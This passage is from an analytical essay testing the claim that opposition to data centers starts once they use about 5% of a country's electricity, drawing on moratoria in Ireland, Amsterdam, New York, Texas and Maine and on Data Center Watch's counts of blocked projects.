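The IDCA bases its headroom figures on a separate number, 6.25%, which comes from an "optimized model" of a country with ideal socioeconomic conditions and a strong grid that gets 95% of its power from renewable sources. The 6.25% is an assumption about how much a good grid could carry, not a measure of when people start to object.

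The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a country that reached the model's ideal share would already be past the level at which the IDCA expects significant pushback. People might accept more data centers under ideal conditions, but no country has those conditions.

The 6.25% doesn't work as a forecast of where growth stops either. If 29.2 GW is 6% of US electricity, 6.25% is 30.4 GW, only 1.2 GW more. Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to add 68 TWh in 2026, or 7.8 GW of average draw, and at that rate they would add 1.2 GW in about two months. Data center construction in the main US markets was still rising in the first half of 2026, by almost 25%, according to figures from the property firm CBRE in Channel Dive (2026).

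### Countries that restricted building

Ireland provides the strongest evidence of a link between high shares and restrictions. By 2021 its electricity system had reached the limit of what it could absorb, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*. EirGrid, the national grid operator, warned that demand in Dublin was straining the system's physical capacity. By then data centers used more than a tenth of the country's metered electricity, and in 2023 they used more than all urban households, according to official figures in IIEA's *Data Centre’s in Ireland*.

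But Ireland had reached 5% in 2015, about six years before the grid ran short. It now connects new data centers only if they get at least 80% of their annual electricity from newly built Irish renewable plants and have generators or batteries on site or nearby, according to ThinkSet, a business magazine.

Amsterdam, like Dublin, has had to pause new projects in recent years for lack of grid capacity, the IEA reports. *Grids for data centres*, a study by the energy think tank Ember, says Dutch data centers used 7% of the country's electricity in 2024. The share may have been lower when Amsterdam paused projects, if data centers' use was growing, so the 2024 figure doesn't show that the country had already passed 5%.

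An analyst quoted in GIXtools' *Ireland says there will be no computation without generation* lists Singapore and Denmark among the countries that have imposed moratoria or related limits over energy use. The IDCA says companies have relieved some of the pressure on Singapore by building across the border in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia. Some of the opposition seems to have moved there too. Residents of Johor's Gelang Patah district protested against a very large data center in February, according to adetokunbo's blog post *Data Center Backlash*.

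These cases suggest that countries with very high shares can run out of grid capacity. That is a weaker claim than the IDCA's, because a grid operator can refuse a connection even if nobody nearby objects to the data center.

### The American reaction

At first sight, the US fits the 5% threshold better. By Smith and colleagues' estimates, data centers' share of US electricity use passed 5% around the end of 2024, and opposition spread quickly in 2025 and 2026.

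Most Americans don't want a data center near them. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked 3,200 people whether they would favor one in their local area "to support artificial intelligence". About 65% were opposed, 45% strongly, and fewer than one in five were in favor. Some of the opposition may have been to AI itself, since the question mentioned it. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's briefing for developers, cites recent polls that put local opposition at 70%. None of these figures shows whether people's views depend on how much of the country's electricity data centers use.

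State legislators introduced more than 200 bills on data centers in 2025 and enacted over 40, according to McGuireWoods. By August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had proposed moratoria, and more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that month that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

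On 14 July 2026, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul, citing utility bills and natural resources, paused state environmental permits for new data centers that can use 50 MW or more, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental review. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). In December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026).

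Maine almost imposed a moratorium first. Its legislature passed one earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center planned for a town that had lost its mill.

The Texas pause on grid connections began on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit the projects first (FOX 4, *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*, 2026). Companies had asked for 474 GW of new power, about 90% of it for data centers (Foley, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*, 2026). The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026), and ERCOT, the grid operator, aimed to finish it by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). The state also paused environmental permits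 but resumed reviewing them in November (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

The Texas order is weaker evidence of public opposition than New York's, because an audit mainly helps a state find out which requests are real. Abbott did, however, mention Texans' quality of life.

The table compares five states that restricted data centers or came close. The counts are from *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government. The rates use approximate populations.

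| State | Data centers, February 2026 | Per million people | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 570 | 65 | Loudoun County paused applications; a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium |
| Oregon | 123 | 29 | Governor asked the environmental regulator to pause permits |
| Texas | 407 | 13 | Governor paused grid connections pending an audit |
| New York | 134 | 7 | Governor paused permits for large sites |
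| Maine | 8 | 6 | Legislature passed a moratorium; governor vetoed it |

The Loudoun County vote in September appears in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The Virginia proposal and the Oregon request appear in DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*.

New York and Maine have the fewest data centers per person of the five states, and ABC News notes that New York has not attracted the biggest hyperscale sites. Virginia has the most but no statewide pause, although EPRI estimates that data centers use 25% of its electricity, as E&E News reported. Five states picked for their restrictions are not a fair sample, and a small server hall counts the same as a large campus. Still, a moratorium passed in Maine despite its low count, which suggests that opposition does not depend mainly on data centers' share of electricity.

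### Data Center Watch's counts

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted figures on the amount of construction that opponents have stopped. The AI intelligence firm 10a Labs runs it, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026).

*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch's first report, covers about two years to March 2025. Data Center Watch searched local news, government filings, petitions and social media in 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft planned sites above 50 MW. It counted a project as blocked if the authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it because of local opposition, and as delayed if its timetable had slipped but the developer was still seeking approval.

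One count included $18 billion of blocked projects, $46 billion of delayed ones, and 142 activist groups. A later count, reported by S&P Global, included 188 groups and about $100 billion of affected projects. PYMNTS reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone.

Three very large projects account for 79% of the first total of $64 billion. One is the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. Another is a $14 billion project in Arizona, which makes up more than three quarters of the blocked amount. Its developer withdrew it in May 2024 but announced a similar one nearby three months later, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the second proposal as a separate project, so the first still counts as blocked. The delayed group includes projects in Midlothian, Virginia, and Fort Worth, Texas, that local authorities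 had already approved despite the opposition.

The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) includes delayed projects in that total, despite its headline. McGuireWoods attributes $64 billion of blocked or delayed projects to the local restrictions in force by August 2026, but that figure seems to be the old total to March 2025, applied to later events.

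Projects are also delayed for reasons other than opposition. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape", because regulation, utility capacity and market conditions also matter. Up to half of the data center projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, according to a report by the research firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), which describes the report, lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment among the causes.

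Even so, the totals grew much faster than data centers' share of US electricity. The first total averages $8 billion a quarter, and the figure for early 2026 is 16 times that, while the share rose by only about a third over the same period. Opposition might have surged because the country crossed a threshold, but developers were also proposing more and larger projects. The published totals don't include the fraction of all proposals that met opposition, which is needed to separate these explanations.

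### Opposition below 5%

Organized opposition in the US began before data centers used 5% of the country's electricity. Their share was about 4.2% in 2023. In November 2022, officials in Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely deferred a data center project under pressure from its neighbors. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data center, and the port's new board canceled the project in July. Opponents in Northern Virginia formed the Data Center Reform Coalition the same year.

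These disputes were local, so the IDCA could reasonably reply that they were not yet "significant" national pushback. Its overview doesn't define "significant", which makes the claim hard to disprove.

A bigger problem is that, if the IDCA is right about where there is angst, three of the nine countries on its own list became uneasy at or below 5%. Data centers in the UK probably use 2.4% to 3.6% of the country's electricity, or about 2% if only the metered commercial sites count. Ember's UK estimate for 2024 is higher, at 4%, but still below the threshold. The share is about 3.7% in Switzerland and 4% to 5% in Germany.

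Data centers have also met opposition in Latin America. Opponents of a $200 million Google project in Canelones, Uruguay, objected that it would take 7.6 million liters of water a day from the public drinking supply, according to adetokunbo, who also mentions protests in Chile. The New Republic reports that companies in the region have built on sites that affect Indigenous communities without getting their consent. Data centers probably use a low share of these countries' electricity, but the shares are hard to check. Mexico, for example, doesn't require data centers to report their electricity use.

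High shares don't always lead governments to restrict data center construction. Germany's government aims to double data center capacity by 2030, according to Rabobank's *The great electrification*. Germany would be a clear exception to any rule that restrictions follow high shares if the IDCA's figure of 9.5% were correct, but much less of one at 4% to 5%. France, at 2% in Ember's figures, is also encouraging investment, as the IDCA would predict.

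### What opponents object to

Data Center Watch describes what opponents said in each dispute. In the accounts of 12 projects in its first report, opponents mention noise seven times and electricity supply or rates three times. Other complaints concern water, traffic, tall buildings, property values and a Civil War battlefield. None of these opponents objects to data centers' share of national electricity.

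The ranking of concerns varies with the source. Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells data center services, reports that water comes up in more than 40% of contested projects, followed by electricity use and rates, then noise. Water is also a main concern in a Utah dispute that Darbro describes, where residents fear for the Great Salt Lake. The governor's office says the project will not draw from the lake.

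Opponents also complain that data centers create few permanent jobs. A finished data center often needs only 20 to 50 staff, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Scott cites studies that found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for each permanent one. Some people also oppose AI in general, and a Data Center Watch researcher told Fortune (2026) that such arguments come from both the right and the left.

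Most of these harms depend on where a site is. A family living beside a noisy cooling plant hears it whether data centers use 1% or 10% of the country's electricity. Local concentration may matter more than the national share, which doesn't show clusters like the one in Slough. Virginia had 42 of Data Center Watch's 142 opposition groups, or 30%, but only about 14% of the data centers in Scott's counts. This is some evidence that opposition grows where data centers cluster, but it doesn't suggest that opposition begins at 5% or any other level.

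The Next Web reports that a rumor of a data center has sometimes been enough to start a campaign against it. Such a campaign can't be a reaction to that data center's electricity use, because it doesn't exist yet, although residents may have seen what happened elsewhere.

A national share could most plausibly matter through electricity bills. If data centers take up spare capacity and utilities must build more, households may pay part of the cost, even far from any site. Bills had become a voting issue before the 2026 midterm elections, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). In *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF accepts that higher household bills are a legitimate concern, but blames the rules for recovering grid costs rather than demand from data centers. It also argues that electricity use is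 a problem only if it leads to some concrete failure.

On either view, the share at which bills rise would differ between countries. A grid with plenty of spare power could easily supply 8% of its electricity to data centers, while one with little could have difficulty at 3%. The speed of growth would matter too, since utilities need years to build power lines. The timing of the American reaction may reflect data centers' large part in the recent growth of US demand more than their reaching a share of 5% or 6%.

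### How to test the threshold

The IDCA therefore bases its 5% figure on a rough association in a few countries, and it has probably got several of those countries' shares wrong. Opposition may well increase as data centers use more electricity, but there is no evidence of a sudden change at 5%.

A proper test would include places with and without disputes. For each country and year, researchers would record data centers' metered share of national electricity, the number of large projects proposed, and the fraction that met organised opposition or that authorities refused. If the IDCA is right, that fraction should be low up to about 5% and then jump. If local harms matter more, it should depend on factors such as how close the sites are to homes. But few countries publish metered shares, so an international comparison would have very little data near the threshold.

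US states would be easier to compare, because there are 50 of them and they share a national press and federal politics. If utilities begin reporting sales to data centers on Form 861, researchers could calculate each state's share every year and compare it with the dates of local bans. They would also need to account for changes in household electricity prices and how much new capacity developers propose. The most useful states to study would be those that pass 5% while household prices stay flat and those below 5% where prices rise quickly.
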